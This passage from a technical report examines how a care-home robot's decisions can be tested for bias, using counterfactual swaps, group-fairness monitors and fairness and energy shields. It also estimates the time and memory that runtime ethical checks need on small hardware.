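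In this form, the test also misses proxies. Suppose the resident in room 7 asks for water and the recogniser gives the request a score of 0.60. The module changes "strong accent" to "no strong accent" but leaves the score at 0.60, so the planner again puts him last and the decision passes. If he really had spoken without the accent, the score might have been 0.95 and he would have had his water. The module needs to know what else would have changed. With x(a) for the information the robot would have about him if his attribute were a, the better test is

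D(x(a), a) = D(x(a′), a′).

This may be feasible for speech, because software could generate the same sentence in another accent and run the recogniser on it. Other attributes are harder. For diabetes, for instance, the module would have to estimate what a resident's glucose would be without the disease.

Even in an experiment, it is difficult to change only one attribute. Morla and colleagues gave each profile six names that signalled race and gender, but names that signal race also signal social class, so the models may have reacted to either. In photographs, clothes and backgrounds cause the same problem. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore edited only the faces in a set of 480 images. The five models it tested still treated demographic groups differently, and the size of the difference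 depended heavily on the task.

A test's wording can also determine whether it detects bias. GPT-3.5 predicted a dirty room for a "gypsy" but not for a "Romani" person, although the words refer to the same group and many Romani people consider the first a slur. A test that used only "Romani" would have missed the bias. Bias can also depend on how attributes combine. Mistral 7B gave a probability of about 0.2 that a white autistic man's room would be dirty, and about 0.5 for a Black autistic man.

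Some planners give different answers to the same input, so a decision can change by chance after a single swap. Repeated runs help only if the comparison is fair. Morla and colleagues found that most of the apparent bias in an early draft of their work came from comparing the spread of scores across six names with the difference between two runs of the same profile. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they had taken for substantial bias. But even if the names have no effect, the gap between the highest and lowest of six random scores is on average 2.25 times the gap between two.

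A module can avoid imaginary people by comparing real ones. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a monitor that stores every past decision and raises an alarm when two similar cases had different outcomes. If d measures the distance between two inputs or two outcomes, the alarm condition is

d(x, x′) ≤ ε and d(D(x), D(x′)) > δ.

The monitor also lists the matching cases so a person can examine them. Someone still has to define "similar". If the definition includes the confidence score, rooms 7 and 12 do not count as similar and the monitor raises no alert. A small care home may also have few close matches.

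### The four cases compared

The table shows the result of each test in the four care-home cases. The narrow swap changes only the attribute, while the full swap also changes everything that depends on it.

| Case | Correct result | Ban | List | Narrow swap | Full swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low glucose goes first | pass | pass | pass | pass | flag |
| Strong accent goes last | flag | pass | flag | pass | flag |
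| Slower driving near a wheelchair | pass | flag | pass | flag | flag |
| Voice announcement to a deaf resident | flag | pass | pass | pass | flag |

The full swap flags all four because the attribute makes a difference in each. If the resident in room 12 had diabetes, he might have low glucose too and get his water sooner. If the deaf resident could hear, she would answer and the robot would stay. The full swap therefore detects influence well but doesn't show whether that influence is legitimate.

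The list can supply that judgement. Let r stand for the permitted reasons that apply, such as a low glucose reading. The module holds r fixed and lets everything else change with the attribute:

D(r, x(a), a) = D(r, x(a′), a′).

The first and third cases in the table pass when the glucose readings and the wheelchair's position are held fixed. The other two fail because the confidence score and the missing answer are free to change. All four results are correct. The order of questions is also similar to that of a court, which looks for a disadvantage and then for a justification.

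Four invented cases are a weak test, and the combination still has the weaknesses of its parts. If someone adds "no answer at the door" to the permitted reasons, the deaf resident's case passes again. The module must also estimate x(a′) well and run the planner at least twice, within the deadline.

A large model could in principle replace the list by judging each difference directly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, tested ten models on questions where half the cases called for equal treatment and half for different treatment. Across four sets of questions, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 57% to 68% of the time, while always answering "treat them equally" would have scored 50%. In three sets, it recognised only 17% to 40% of the cases that called for different treatment. Telling it to give an unbiased answer lowered this share, in one set from 17%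 to zero. If it were judging the robot, it might well object to priority for low glucose.

Zhang and colleagues then added a first step in which the models had to decide whether group membership mattered. GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy rose in two sets and fell in the other two, partly because in one of them it now labelled differences as relevant in almost every question. When the team supplied the correct answer to the first step, its accuracy reached 69% to 86%, which gives some support for having people write down in advance which differences matter. The model had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning, and the questions covered disputed subjects such as affirmative action. A newer model allowed to reason first would probably do better on a case like a drinks queue.

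### Testing for bias without labelling people

The module can run a swap test for accent only if it knows, or guesses, that the resident in room 7 has one. Azeem and colleagues write that a robot might learn such things by talking to the person, by talking to others, or by making predictions from camera images. Residents may not have agreed to any of these, and some of the guesses will be wrong. Once the robot has stored the attribute, the planner may start to use it too, so a module meant to detect bias could give the planner information that lets it discriminate.

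*Introduction and statutory machinery*, from LAG, quotes a section of the UK's Equality Act that seems to fit the deaf resident. The section forbids treating a disabled person unfavourably because of something that arises from the disability, such as silence at the door, unless the treatment is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. It exempts those who did not know of the disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know. A care home with her medical records could hardly rely on that exemption, even if nobody had told the robot.

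The home could reduce the problem by testing the recogniser before the robot starts work, using recordings from volunteers with different accents. If confidence scores differ between accents, the home knows that confidence is a proxy, without needing labels for its residents. During operation, the module could then give every open request the same confidence score and check whether the queue changes. This requires no guess about anyone's origin, but it only works for proxies that somebody already suspects.

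A robot serving a resident with a disability often needs to know what the resident requires but not why. The instruction "Flash the light at room 5 and wait two minutes" is enough to serve the deaf resident and contains no diagnosis. A visitor could still infer something from the flashing light, so the resident should have a say in its use.

### How many alarms would be right?

Because most decisions are not biased, even a fairly accurate test would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 50 of 10,000 decisions are biased, and a test catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

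| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Not biased | about 498 | about 9,452 | 9,950 |
| Total | about 543 | about 9,457 | 10,000 |

Only 45 of the 543 alarms are right, or about 8%. In general, if a share b of decisions is biased and the test flags a share s of the biased decisions and f of the others, the share of correct alarms is

s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

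In this example, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.45% for half the alarms to be right. Catching all 50 biased decisions would barely help, because about 498 false alarms would remain.

The robot makes 10,000 decisions in under 17 minutes, far too fast for anyone to review the alarms, so the module should test a decision only when the robot commits to a delivery. With 200 deliveries a day and the same rates, there would be about 11 alarms a day, one of which would be correct. A staff member could review them in the evening.

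A second test could filter the alarms. If it had the same error rates and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would keep about 40 of the 45 correct alarms and 25 of the 498 false ones, and 62% of the remaining alarms would be correct. Independence is unlikely, though, because both tests would probably depend on the same microphones and the same list of reasons.

How the robot responds to an alarm matters as much as the alarm's accuracy. An enforcer that reordered the queue after every alarm would change about 498 legitimate decisions, and some of those changes could delay food for the resident with low glucose. Asking a resident to repeat a request takes a few seconds, so doing it after a false alarm does little harm. When the same residents come last day after day, the pattern is easier to find in totals than in single decisions. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026)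 monitor such totals for lending and hiring systems with their tool *FairMon*.

### What nobody has tested yet

The 90% and 5% in this example are assumptions. As of December 2026, no published study seems to have tested whether a complete robot module, from sensors to verdict, can tell biased decisions from legitimate ones. The module by De Sanctis and colleagues comes closest, but its evaluation, which used expert interviews and 750 random cases, did not require it to judge whether a difference in treatment was biased. Liu and colleagues made a robot's choices more even without judging any single choice, and Gupta and colleagues tested their monitor on standard data sets, not on a robot.

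A proper test would take a lot of work. Researchers would need roughly 100 biased decisions to measure a catch rate of 90% to within about six percentage points. If one decision in 200 is biased, they would have to collect 20,000 decisions and have people label each one, probably with many disagreements. It would be easier to plant bias, as Morla and colleagues did to check that their benchmark could detect a large known disparity. A care home could do the same in a trial with volunteers, by lowering some volunteers' confidence scores and counting how many of the resulting delays the module flags.

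## How is bias found that shows only across many decisions?

A robot can put a group of people at a disadvantage through decisions that are each easy to defend. A monitor can find this bias by comparing how often each group gets a good outcome. This takes almost no computing power, but in a small care home it can take months to show that a difference is more than chance. A fairness shield acts sooner by reversing some of the planner's decisions to keep the difference within a limit, but some of the reversed decisions may have been legitimate.

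### Small disadvantages that add up

Suppose two residents ask for water within seconds of each other, and the planner first serves the one with the higher confidence score. A delivery takes four minutes, so the other resident waits that much longer. Somebody had to go second, and four minutes is too short to break a rule about long waits.

Suppose a resident with a strong accent is in five such ties a day and loses nine out of ten. She spends 18 extra minutes a day waiting, while someone who wins nine out of ten spends two. Over a month, the difference is eight hours.

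Rules for single decisions are poorly suited to finding bias that shows only across many. Nashed and colleagues point out that researchers on ethical decision-making usually judge a system by whether it follows a set of rules, whereas many definitions of fairness compare how often a system fails different groups. That comparison needs a record of many decisions.

### Ways to compare groups

Call a delivery prompt if it arrives within ten minutes of the request. For each group g, the monitor counts the requests, n_g, and the prompt deliveries, s_g. Demographic parity requires the two groups' rates to differ by no more than a limit κ:

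|s_a / n_a − s_b / n_b| ≤ κ.

To compare two groups, the monitor has to store only four whole numbers, the number of requests and the number of prompt deliveries for each group. If residents with strong accents made 880 requests and got 616 prompt deliveries, their rate is 70%. If the other residents made 880 requests and got 748 prompt deliveries, their rate is 85%, and the gap is 15 percentage points.

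Demographic parity does not take account of legitimate reasons, as *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) points out. Suppose the robot always serves residents with low glucose promptly and serves 60% of all other requests promptly, whatever the accent:

| | Strong accent: requests | Prompt | Other residents: requests | Prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low glucose | 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
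| Normal glucose | 90 | 54 | 60 | 36 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 100 | 76 |

The gap is 12 points, even though the robot treats people with the same medical need identically. Conditional statistical parity avoids this false alarm by comparing only people who share a relevant characteristic. It needs eight counters instead of four, which is still very few, but each pair of counters collects data more slowly.

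Equal opportunity also compares rates, but counts only the people who should have had the good outcome. In lending, these are the applicants who would repay. In the care home, they could be the residents who really asked for water, which excludes "requests" that the microphone picked up from a television. The monitor can confirm that a request was genuine only afterwards, for instance when a resident accepts the glass. If the recogniser discards a genuine request from room 7 as noise, nobody may ever find out, so the measure leaves out the worst cases.

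Equalized odds adds a limit on the difference in false positives, such as needless deliveries. Baumeister and colleagues added operators for conditional probabilities to their monitoring tool, so a user can write this requirement almost as it appears in a textbook and get an alarm when the system breaks it.

### How many decisions it takes

A gap between two groups on a single day is weak evidence of bias. Suppose the planner gives everyone a 50% chance of a prompt delivery and each group gets 20 deliveries a day. The groups' rates of prompt delivery will still differ by 20 points or more on about one day in four.

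Hoeffding's inequality gives a safe sample size. For n independent yes-or-no outcomes, the probability that the measured rate is wrong by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). If δ is the risk of error the home accepts, it needs

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Suppose the home wants to know both groups' rates to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence in the two together. Allowing a 2.5% risk for each group gives δ = 0.025 and ε = 0.05. The formula then gives 876.4, so the home needs 877 decisions per group. A group that gets 20 deliveries a day reaches this number in 44 days. A group that gets four a day needs 220 days, or more than seven months.

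Even then, the home would know the gap only roughly. With measured rates of 70% and 85%, the true rates lie between 65% and 75% and between 80% and 90%, so the true gap could be anything from 5 to 25 points. The home would know that residents with strong accents do worse, but not whether the gap exceeds a ten-point limit. To know the gap within five points, it would need each rate within 2.5 points, which takes 3,506 decisions per group, or almost two and a half years at four a day.

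Hoeffding's inequality gives a cautious figure of 877 decisions, whereas the usual normal approximation would require about 500. But the calculation also assumes independent decisions, and a care home serves the same people every day. If all four daily deliveries go to one woman, the home learns much more about how the robot serves her than about how it treats people with her accent in general.

The formula also covers only one look at the data, on a date chosen in advance. A manager who checks every morning has many chances to see a misleading gap. Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, therefore distinguish error bounds that hold at all times together from weaker bounds that hold at each time separately. Dividing the permitted risk among the looks is a crude way to get the stronger bounds. With 89 daily looks, the requirement rises to 1,775 decisions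 per group, so at 20 decisions per group a day the manager would wait 89 days instead of 44.

### How a fairness shield plans ahead

Residents have to wait while a monitor collects evidence. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) presents an enforcer, called a shield, that acts from the first decision. For each person, the shield receives the person's group, the planner's recommendation and the cost of reversing it, then makes the final decision.

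The shield works under a hard limit and a soft one. After a fixed number of decisions T, called the horizon, the gap must be at most κ. Within that constraint, the shield keeps the expected total cost of its reversals as low as possible. It finds the best plan by dynamic programming, which starts from the end and works backwards. Let v(h) be the lowest expected future cost after a history h. At the horizon,

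v(h) = 0 if the gap is at most κ, and ∞ otherwise.

Before the horizon, the next case x has probability θ(x) and reversal cost c(x), and

v(h) = Σ θ(x) · min{ v(h, follow), v(h, reverse) + c(x) }.

A horizon of three requests shows how this works. Let the limit be 50 points and each reversal cost 1. A resident with an accent asked first and had to wait. A resident without one asks second, and the planner recommends a prompt delivery. If the shield allows this, the gap is 100 points with one request to go:

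| Third request | Planner recommends | Final gap if followed | Final gap if reversed | Shield's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accent | prompt | 50 | 100 | follow |
| accent | late | 100 | 50 | reverse |
| no accent | prompt | 100 | 50 | reverse |
| no accent | late | 50 | 100 | follow |

If all four cases are equally likely, the expected cost is 0.5. Reversing the second decision would add an immediate cost of 1 to avoid an expected cost of 0.5, so the shield allows the prompt delivery. In the third row, the shield later meets the limit by delaying water for someone who would otherwise have received it promptly, without benefiting anyone.

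Listing every possible history would take exponentially more time as the horizon grows. Cano and colleagues avoid this by treating histories with the same counts as one, since they have the same future. The table then grows only as T^p, where T is the horizon and p is the number of counters. Demographic parity needs four counters. Equal opportunity needed six in the experiments, because the shield also had to count the people who should not have had the good outcome and remember the last decision until the correct one was known.

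The shield needs an estimate of θ, the mix of cases to come. If the estimate is wrong, the shield reverses more decisions than necessary, but the fairness guarantee still holds.

### Four types of shield

A finite-horizon shield gives no guarantee after its horizon ends. The other three types run in repeated periods, such as a day or a week, and are designed to keep the total gap since the start within the limit at the end of every period. Cano and colleagues tested these periodic types over ten periods of 50 decisions. The last column gives the share of test runs that met the limit, first for demographic parity and then for equal opportunity.

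| Type | Plan | Condition for the guarantee | Runs within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite-horizon | one plan for T decisions | none | 100%, 100% |
| Static-Fair | the same plan in every period | equal numbers from both groups in each period | 96%, 100% |
| Static-BW | keeps each group's rate in a fixed band, no wider than the limit | enough people from each group in each period | 83%, 56% |
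| Dynamic | a new plan for each period, using the full history | enough people from each group in total | 100%, 100% |

Static-Fair shields need their condition because two fair periods can add up to an unfair total. Suppose one resident with an accent and 99 without make requests on Monday, and everyone waits. On Tuesday, 99 residents with an accent and one without make requests, and everyone gets water promptly. The gap between the groups is zero on each day, but over the two days, residents with an accent get water promptly 99% of the time and the others 1%.

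Static-BW (bounded welfare) shields avoid this problem because a group whose rate stays between 60% and 70% every day also has a total rate in that band. With a ten-point band, the guarantee requires at least ten people from each group in every period, so a group with four requests a day would need periods of at least three days. When too few people appear, Static-BW and Dynamic shields stop intervening until the next period.

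### What the shields cost

Cano and colleagues tested the shields on four standard datasets: Adult (income), COMPAS (reoffending), German Credit and Bank Marketing. These contain records about people, not robot data. They trained five kinds of classifier on the datasets, some designed to be fair, and passed the classifiers' decisions through the shields. Without a shield, over 40% of runs exceeded the limit for demographic parity and 65% exceeded the limit for equal opportunity. No runs with finite-horizon shields exceeded either limit.

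*Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that covers the same work, reports how much shields reduce accuracy relative to the unshielded classifier. For demographic parity with a ten-point limit, finite-horizon shields usually reduce accuracy by less than 4%, though on the Bank Marketing dataset they reduce it by 7% to 9%. Among the periodic types, Dynamic shields reduce accuracy by about 0.5% to 2%, Static-Fair shields by 2% to 9% and Static-BW shields by 6% to 12%.

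Equal opportunity was much more expensive, and the losses follow a pattern. This table compares the losses for classifiers trained only for accuracy with the loss from rejecting everyone:

| Dataset | Accuracy without a shield | Accuracy if everyone is rejected | Relative loss from rejecting everyone | Loss with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 85% | 75% | 12% | 12% |
| Bank Marketing | 91% | 89% | 3% | 3% |
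| COMPAS | 65% | 54% | 16–17% | 18–19% |
| German Credit | 75–76% | 30% | 60% | 54–59% |

The close match suggests that these shields often met the limit by rejecting nearly everyone. This is plausible because, over 75 decisions, a small group may include only a few qualified people. One more acceptance can then change the group's rate by more than ten percentage points, so the only sure way to stay within the limit is to treat everyone the same. Cano and colleagues acknowledge that shields can behave like this when people arrive in a very lopsided order, but expect it to be rare. It could be common in a care home with few residents, where the robot would then meet the limit by making everyone wait.

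On a desktop workstation, computing a shield for demographic parity over 100 decisions took about a second and 30 MB of memory. Computing one for equal opportunity over 75 decisions took 1.5 seconds and 1.3 GB, which is a lot for the robot's small board. The home could compute a finite-horizon or static shield beforehand on another machine, but a dynamic shield must be recomputed at the start of every period.

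Longer horizons quickly become impractical because, with four counters, doubling the horizon can multiply the memory needed by 16. A horizon of 1,754 decisions, enough for 877 people from each group, could take nearly 3 TB. Shields therefore work over short horizons, where much of the gap between groups is due to chance. If a planner gives everyone a 50% chance of a favorable decision and handles 50 people from each group, the gap will exceed a ten-point limit in about 27% of runs.

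Cano and colleagues think a shield should correct for bias that arises by chance, because regulators often assess results after a fixed period, and a planner that is fair on average can still produce biased results in a given year. This is debatable, since a resident who loses her place in the queue to offset a chance imbalance might disagree.

### Energy shields

In *Energy Shields for Fairness* (May 2026), Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, from the same group, object that the earlier shields switch abruptly between doing nothing and taking full control. Their energy shield reverses decisions at random, and more often the further the record is from the target.

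Let μ be the share of ties in which the resident with an accent went first. The shield uses a bowl-shaped function ζ(μ), called the energy, which is zero at a chosen point. When a decision would move μ further from that point, the shield reverses it with probability ζ(μ). One function the team tested is

ζ(μ) = 4(μ − 0.5)².

At a share of 50% the shield does nothing, at 40% it reverses 4% of the unfavourable decisions, and at 10% it reverses 64%.

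If the planner alone would let these residents win 10% of ties, this shield raises their share only to about 28%, where the planner's pull and the shield's pull balance. To reach the 50% target, the designers must put the bottom of the bowl beyond it, so that the shield is still pushing when the share is at 50%. At that point in this example, the shield would have to reverse 44% of the unfavourable decisions, or 40% of all ties. The team proved that the share then converges to the target with probability 1. If the planner's own rate is unknown, the shield can estimate it as it runs. If that rate keeps changing, the proof guarantees only a range for the share.

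The short-term guarantee is weaker than the earlier shields' guarantee because it holds with high probability instead of certainty. It can also take many decisions to become useful. Suppose the target is 50%, the tolerated range is 40% to 60% and the planner's own rate is already in that range. The general formula gives an upper bound of 2e^(−t/3200) on the probability of being outside the range after t decisions. This bound falls below 5% only after about 11,800 decisions. The true probability is much lower, and the team computes it exactly for the early decisions.

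For two groups whose decisions don't compete directly, the shield applies the same method to the gap between their rates. The team compared this version with the earlier shields on COMPAS, Adult Income and German Credit, which are again tabular datasets. Each test processed 500 people. The averages over 18 combinations of dataset, attribute and classifier were:

| | Energy | Static-Fair | Dynamic |
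|---|---|---|---|
| Gap after a third of the run | 4.3 points | 4.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Gap at the end | 2.6 points | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |
| Decisions reversed | 24.7 | 23.5 | 5.9 |

Energy shields had a smaller final gap than Static-Fair shields in 15 of the 18 combinations. The three exceptions all concerned gender in German Credit, and in one of these the final gap was 9.5 points, above the energy shield's long-run target of 7.5. The comparison with Dynamic shields is uneven because the older shields were built only to meet a target of 15 points. The Dynamic shields met that target with about a quarter as many reversals, so they may suit a home that wants to interfere as little as possible.

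At run time, an energy shield only has to update a few counters, evaluate one function and draw a random number, which should be easy for a small board. Cano and colleagues describe the periodic shields as heavier to run but give no timings for either type. Choosing the energy function takes longer, because the exact calculation time grows with the square of the number of decisions covered, but the home can do this in advance.

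### When the target conflicts with a good reason

The main objection to both designs is that they may reverse a legitimate decision to meet a group target. Fairness shields do not receive the facts that would justify a decision. Cano and colleagues leave out every fact about a person except their group, because the planner has already used the other facts to produce its recommendation and the cost.

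In the glucose example, the robot promptly served 64 of 100 requests from residents with accents and 76 of 100 from the others. Medical reasons explained the whole gap, but a shield with a ten-point limit would still have to act. It could meet the limit by speeding up one late delivery to a resident with an accent and delaying one prompt delivery to a resident without one. Of the 76 prompt deliveries to residents without accents, 40 went to people with low glucose. If every reversal carries the same penalty, the shield is as likely to delay one of those 40 as any of the other 36.

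If the groups correspond to ethnic origin, using a shield that makes someone wait because of their group could also be direct discrimination, which a legitimate aim cannot justify under EU law.

One reply is to give some reversals a higher penalty. Cano Córdoba's thesis bases the penalty on the classifier's confidence, so that the shield tends to reverse borderline decisions. The home could instead set a very high penalty for delaying a resident with low glucose. But the shield assigns an infinite penalty to breaking a limit, so it would still delay that resident if there were no other way to stay within the limit. There is also no evidence yet that varying the penalties preserves accuracy, because the thesis reports the same losses as the earlier experiments, in which every reversal had the same penalty. A safer solution is to exclude medical priorities from both the shield's control and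 its counts, in line with conditional statistical parity.

The home could also restrict the shield to near-ties, such as requests made within two minutes of each other. Nobody then loses much from a reversal, and a few reversals may be enough. With rates of 70% and 85% over 100 requests each, every reversal closes the gap by two points, so three would bring it from 15 points to 9. But the shield can then no longer guarantee the limit, because there may be too few near-ties.

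Alerts avoid reversals and let a person look for the cause. That person would then find a medical explanation like the one in the glucose example before anyone lost her place. But for a group with four deliveries a day, a well-founded alert could take seven months.

For the care home, the best combination is probably a shield that acts only on near-ties and a monitor that alerts the manager to any remaining gap. Neither experiment tested this combination, and a drinks queue differs from a loan dataset in important ways, because the same residents return every day and a prompt delivery to one can make another late. If the manager traced the gap to the confidence score and had the planner break ties by order of arrival instead, the shield would rarely need to act.

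## How much time and memory do the checks take?

Evaluating a short list of written rules takes a millisecond or two on a fast computer and needs very little memory. Passing messages between programs takes much longer, and establishing the facts that the rules depend on, such as whether a resident is distressed, probably does too. Nobody seems to have timed a complete ethical module, including its sensing, on a small robot's own computer. The available measurements cover parts of the process: sensing the conditions, evaluating the rules, passing messages and recording what happened.

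### Sensing the conditions

Rule S2, which decides what the rehabilitation robot does when a patient stops exercising, has five yes-or-no conditions. A processor can test five stored values in less than a microsecond.

Obtaining the values a rule needs can take far longer than checking them. Detecting low glucose takes little computation because the patient's watch sends a number, which the module compares with a limit. Detecting a long wait takes one subtraction. But detecting that a resident is distressed requires a trained model that interprets a face or a voice, and even a compact image model typically performs hundreds of millions of multiplications per picture.

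Some conditions take time to detect on any computer because the evidence is slow to appear. Shim and Arkin's robot counts loud speech as yelling only if it continues for longer than a set time. If that time is two seconds, a faster processor won't detect the yelling any sooner.

A slow model can run at its own pace and store each answer with a time stamp, so that the rule check reads the latest stored answer instead of waiting for a new one. If the model takes a new picture every second and needs 0.4 seconds to process it, the stored answer describes the resident as she was up to 1.4 seconds earlier, which is recent enough to detect distress. Each rule should set a maximum age for its evidence, such as the ten-minute limit for glucose readings in the care home's list of permitted reasons.

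### Timings for the rehabilitation robot

De Sanctis and colleagues timed their module in the same 750 random cases they used to test whether it applied its rules correctly. They timed the whole module from when the test program changed a condition to when the program received the resulting obligation.

| | Average | 99th percentile | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule model alone | 1.68 ms | 8 ms | 64 ms |
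| Enforcer, including the rule model | 43.6 ms | 56 ms | 297 ms |
| Whole module, including the enforcer | 76.1 ms | 93 ms | 104 ms |

The rule model took only about 2% of the average total time. The other 42 milliseconds in the enforcer were probably spent running its Python code and calling the rule model, which ran as a separate program. Translating the conditions and obligations and passing messages took roughly another 32 milliseconds, including an average WiFi round trip of 3.4 milliseconds.

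The enforcer's longest time exceeds the whole module's because the whole-module figures leave out changes in a condition that lead to no obligation, and most changes are of this kind. De Sanctis and colleagues point out that the robot loses no time when the enforcer is slow to find that nothing needs doing. This is true of a wrapper, which lets the robot carry on in the meantime. With a veto, the robot would have to wait for permission, so the 297 milliseconds would delay it.

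The care-home robot has 100 milliseconds for each decision, but sensing and planning use 70 of those, which leaves 30 for the check. The checks took 76.1 milliseconds on average, and none of the 750 would have finished in time, since the fastest took 63. On a drinks round, receiving an obligation one decision late does little harm because a delivery takes four minutes.

The module ran on a workstation with an Intel Xeon processor, and only the test program ran on the robot's Raspberry Pi 4B. The study therefore does not show that the module fits on a small robot, although De Sanctis and colleagues call the set-up a "worst-case" scenario because of the robot's limited computer. They measured time but not memory use.

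In a further 250 cases, the team ran every component on a 2020 laptop and reported an average overhead of 0.113 milliseconds, which is inconsistent with the other figures. The rule model alone took 15 times as long on the workstation, and never less than one millisecond. Running everything on the laptop removes the WiFi connection, but that would save only a few milliseconds. The unit may be wrong, because 0.113 *seconds* would be plausible for a slower computer. In that case, an average check on the laptop would take longer than the care-home robot's entire decision.

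### Longer lists of rules

To find out how the time grows, De Sanctis and colleagues generated 110 artificial rule sets with between 20 and 1,200 clauses, counting each default rule and each hedge clause as one. With N clauses, the rule model's time T grew approximately as

T ∝ N^2.07.

Doubling the number of clauses therefore multiplies the time by 2^2.07, or about 4.2. The rule model took about 3 milliseconds for 20 clauses, 15 milliseconds for 80 clauses and 300 milliseconds for around 300 clauses. If the formula holds to the end of the range, 1,200 clauses would take about five seconds.

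Existing rule sets are much smaller. The rehabilitation robot has 23 clauses, and the largest published set in the team's comparison, for a car, has about 58. But a care home could accidentally make checks slow by writing a separate copy of the 23 clauses for each of 30 residents. That would make 690 clauses, and by the formula one check would take more than a second and a half. Running the 23-clause model once for each resident would take about 50 milliseconds (30 × 1.68), and less if the module ran it only for residents whose conditions had changed.

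The steep growth comes from this particular software. A program that tests every clause once takes time proportional to the number of clauses. Monitors written in the language *RTLola* scale more like this. In *An Intermediate Program Representation for Optimizing Stream-Based Languages* (2025), their running time rose linearly with the number of values they had to compute.

### Average and worst-case time

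To guarantee that a check meets its deadline, engineers need to know its worst-case time, the longest it can take. This may be longer than the longest time measured in a test. At ten decisions a second, the care-home robot would make 750 checks in 75 seconds.

Let p be the probability that a check takes longer than 104 milliseconds. If checks are independent, the chance of seeing no such check in 750 is

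(1 − p)^750,

which is still 5% when p is 0.4%. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of up to about 0.4%, or 144 such checks an hour.

Averages are even less informative, because the rule model's longest check took 38 times as long as its average one. Most of the very slow checks came at the start of a run, probably because the Java program that runs the rules was still warming up. The care home could avoid many of them by running some practice checks before the morning round.

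Other programs on the same computer can also cause delays. In *ros2_tracing*, Bédard, Lütkebohle and Dagenais (2022) recorded a simulated driving system with a task meant to start every 100 milliseconds. One gap between starts lasted 107.8 milliseconds, mainly because the task had to wait 9.9 milliseconds for a free processor. An ethical check in the same position would have been late however quickly it ran.

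Engineers can find a worst-case time by analysing the program instead of timing it. They need an upper limit on the number of steps and on how long each step takes. Every loop must therefore have a fixed maximum number of iterations, and the program should not request extra memory while it runs. This analysis is feasible for a small C program on its own processor but very hard for a chain of Python, Java and WiFi.

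### Memory for rules about time

Many ethical rules contain a time limit, such as "alert the nurse if a request has been open for five minutes". A naive monitor stores every sample from those five minutes, which at ten samples a second is 10 × 300 = 3,000 samples.

*Dynamically Reprogrammable Runtime Monitors for Bounded-time MTL* (Hebballi, Poptani and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version of this method. The monitor keeps a table with a row for each time step the rule covers and a column for each part of the rule. It updates the table whenever a sample arrives, so both memory and time grow with the time limit multiplied by the size of the rule.

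For the nurse rule, one time stamp is enough. The monitor stores the time t₀ at which the request opened, and alerts the nurse when the current time t satisfies

t − t₀ ≥ 300 seconds.

When the robot serves the resident, the monitor deletes the request's time stamp, t₀. If each of 30 residents has one open request, the monitor stores 30 time stamps instead of 90,000 samples.

Other rules need a little more memory. To check for "three calls within five minutes", the module must store the times of the last three calls. To track "the average noise level over five minutes", it must drop old readings. If it updates the average once a second, it can keep a subtotal and a count for each second, which makes 300 pairs however many readings arrive.

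Rules about the future can be expensive. Take "if a resident asks for water, the robot delivers it within five minutes". The monitor may not know for five minutes whether the robot has complied with the rule, and in the meantime it must remember what it is waiting to judge. Kempa, Zhang and colleagues, in *Embedding Online Runtime Verification for Fault Disambiguation on Robonaut2*, calculate the storage for each part of a rule as

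max(longest delay of the other parts − shortest delay of this part, 0) + 1.

The monitor can determine immediately whether a resident has asked for water, but may need 3,000 steps to determine whether it came in time. It therefore reserves 3,001 places to store answers to the first question. Sampling every 20 seconds instead of ten times a second would reduce this to 16 places. An enforcer should avoid this form of rule because it would detect a late delivery only when it could no longer prevent it. The rule "If a request has been open for three minutes, serve it next" needs one time stamp and leaves the robot two minutes to act.

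Memory is not a serious problem on a Raspberry Pi-class board, except for fairness shields, which use large precomputed tables. Such boards have a gigabyte of memory or more, and 90,000 yes-or-no samples fit into about 11 kilobytes. Storage for the rules matters more on the much smaller chips that control a single joint or sensor.

### Monitors built for small hardware

If a care robot runs its monitor on a separate small chip, the monitor doesn't have to wait while the speech recogniser uses the main processor. Several tools generate monitors for such chips and calculate, before the robot starts, how much memory the monitors need.

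R2U2 is a monitor for systems with little computing power. It has C and Rust versions for ordinary processors and a hardware version, which Kempa and colleagues adapted for Robonaut2, a humanoid robot on the International Space Station. Faulty position sensors in the robot's knee could make it freeze until an operator on the ground found the cause. The only space for a monitor was on the field-programmable gate array (FPGA) that already controlled the knee. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

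The existing version of R2U2 did not fit on the chip, so the team redesigned it. The new version raised logic use from 51.2% to 79.8% and memory use from 2 to 27 of the chip's 32 blocks. On a Robonaut2 on the ground, it identified the fault in recorded data without false alarms.

The corrected rules were much larger than the first draft, which assumed that one of the sensors could be trusted during a fault. Recorded data showed that it could not. After the team removed duplicate parts from both versions, the draft needed 14 instructions and the corrected version needed 100. A care home that checks its draft rules against real cases should expect them to grow somewhat too, and should leave room for this.

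RTLola also runs on FPGAs. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) used it to generate three sets of checks for an unmanned helicopter, including one for whether the helicopter had left its permitted area. Each set needed less than 600 bytes of memory and, by the design software's estimates, would draw at most 0.156 watts when idle and 2.1 watts at its peak. A Raspberry Pi 4B draws about 2.7 watts when idle and 6.4 watts at its peak. This comparison somewhat favours the FPGA, because a robot would need it in addition to its main computer.

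Simple rules can need far less hardware. In *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems* (2020), a monitor for one rule used less than 2% of a small FPGA's logic and none of its memory blocks. The helicopter's checks each used around half of their chip's logic or more, because they involved calculations such as averages over time and the points where two lines cross.

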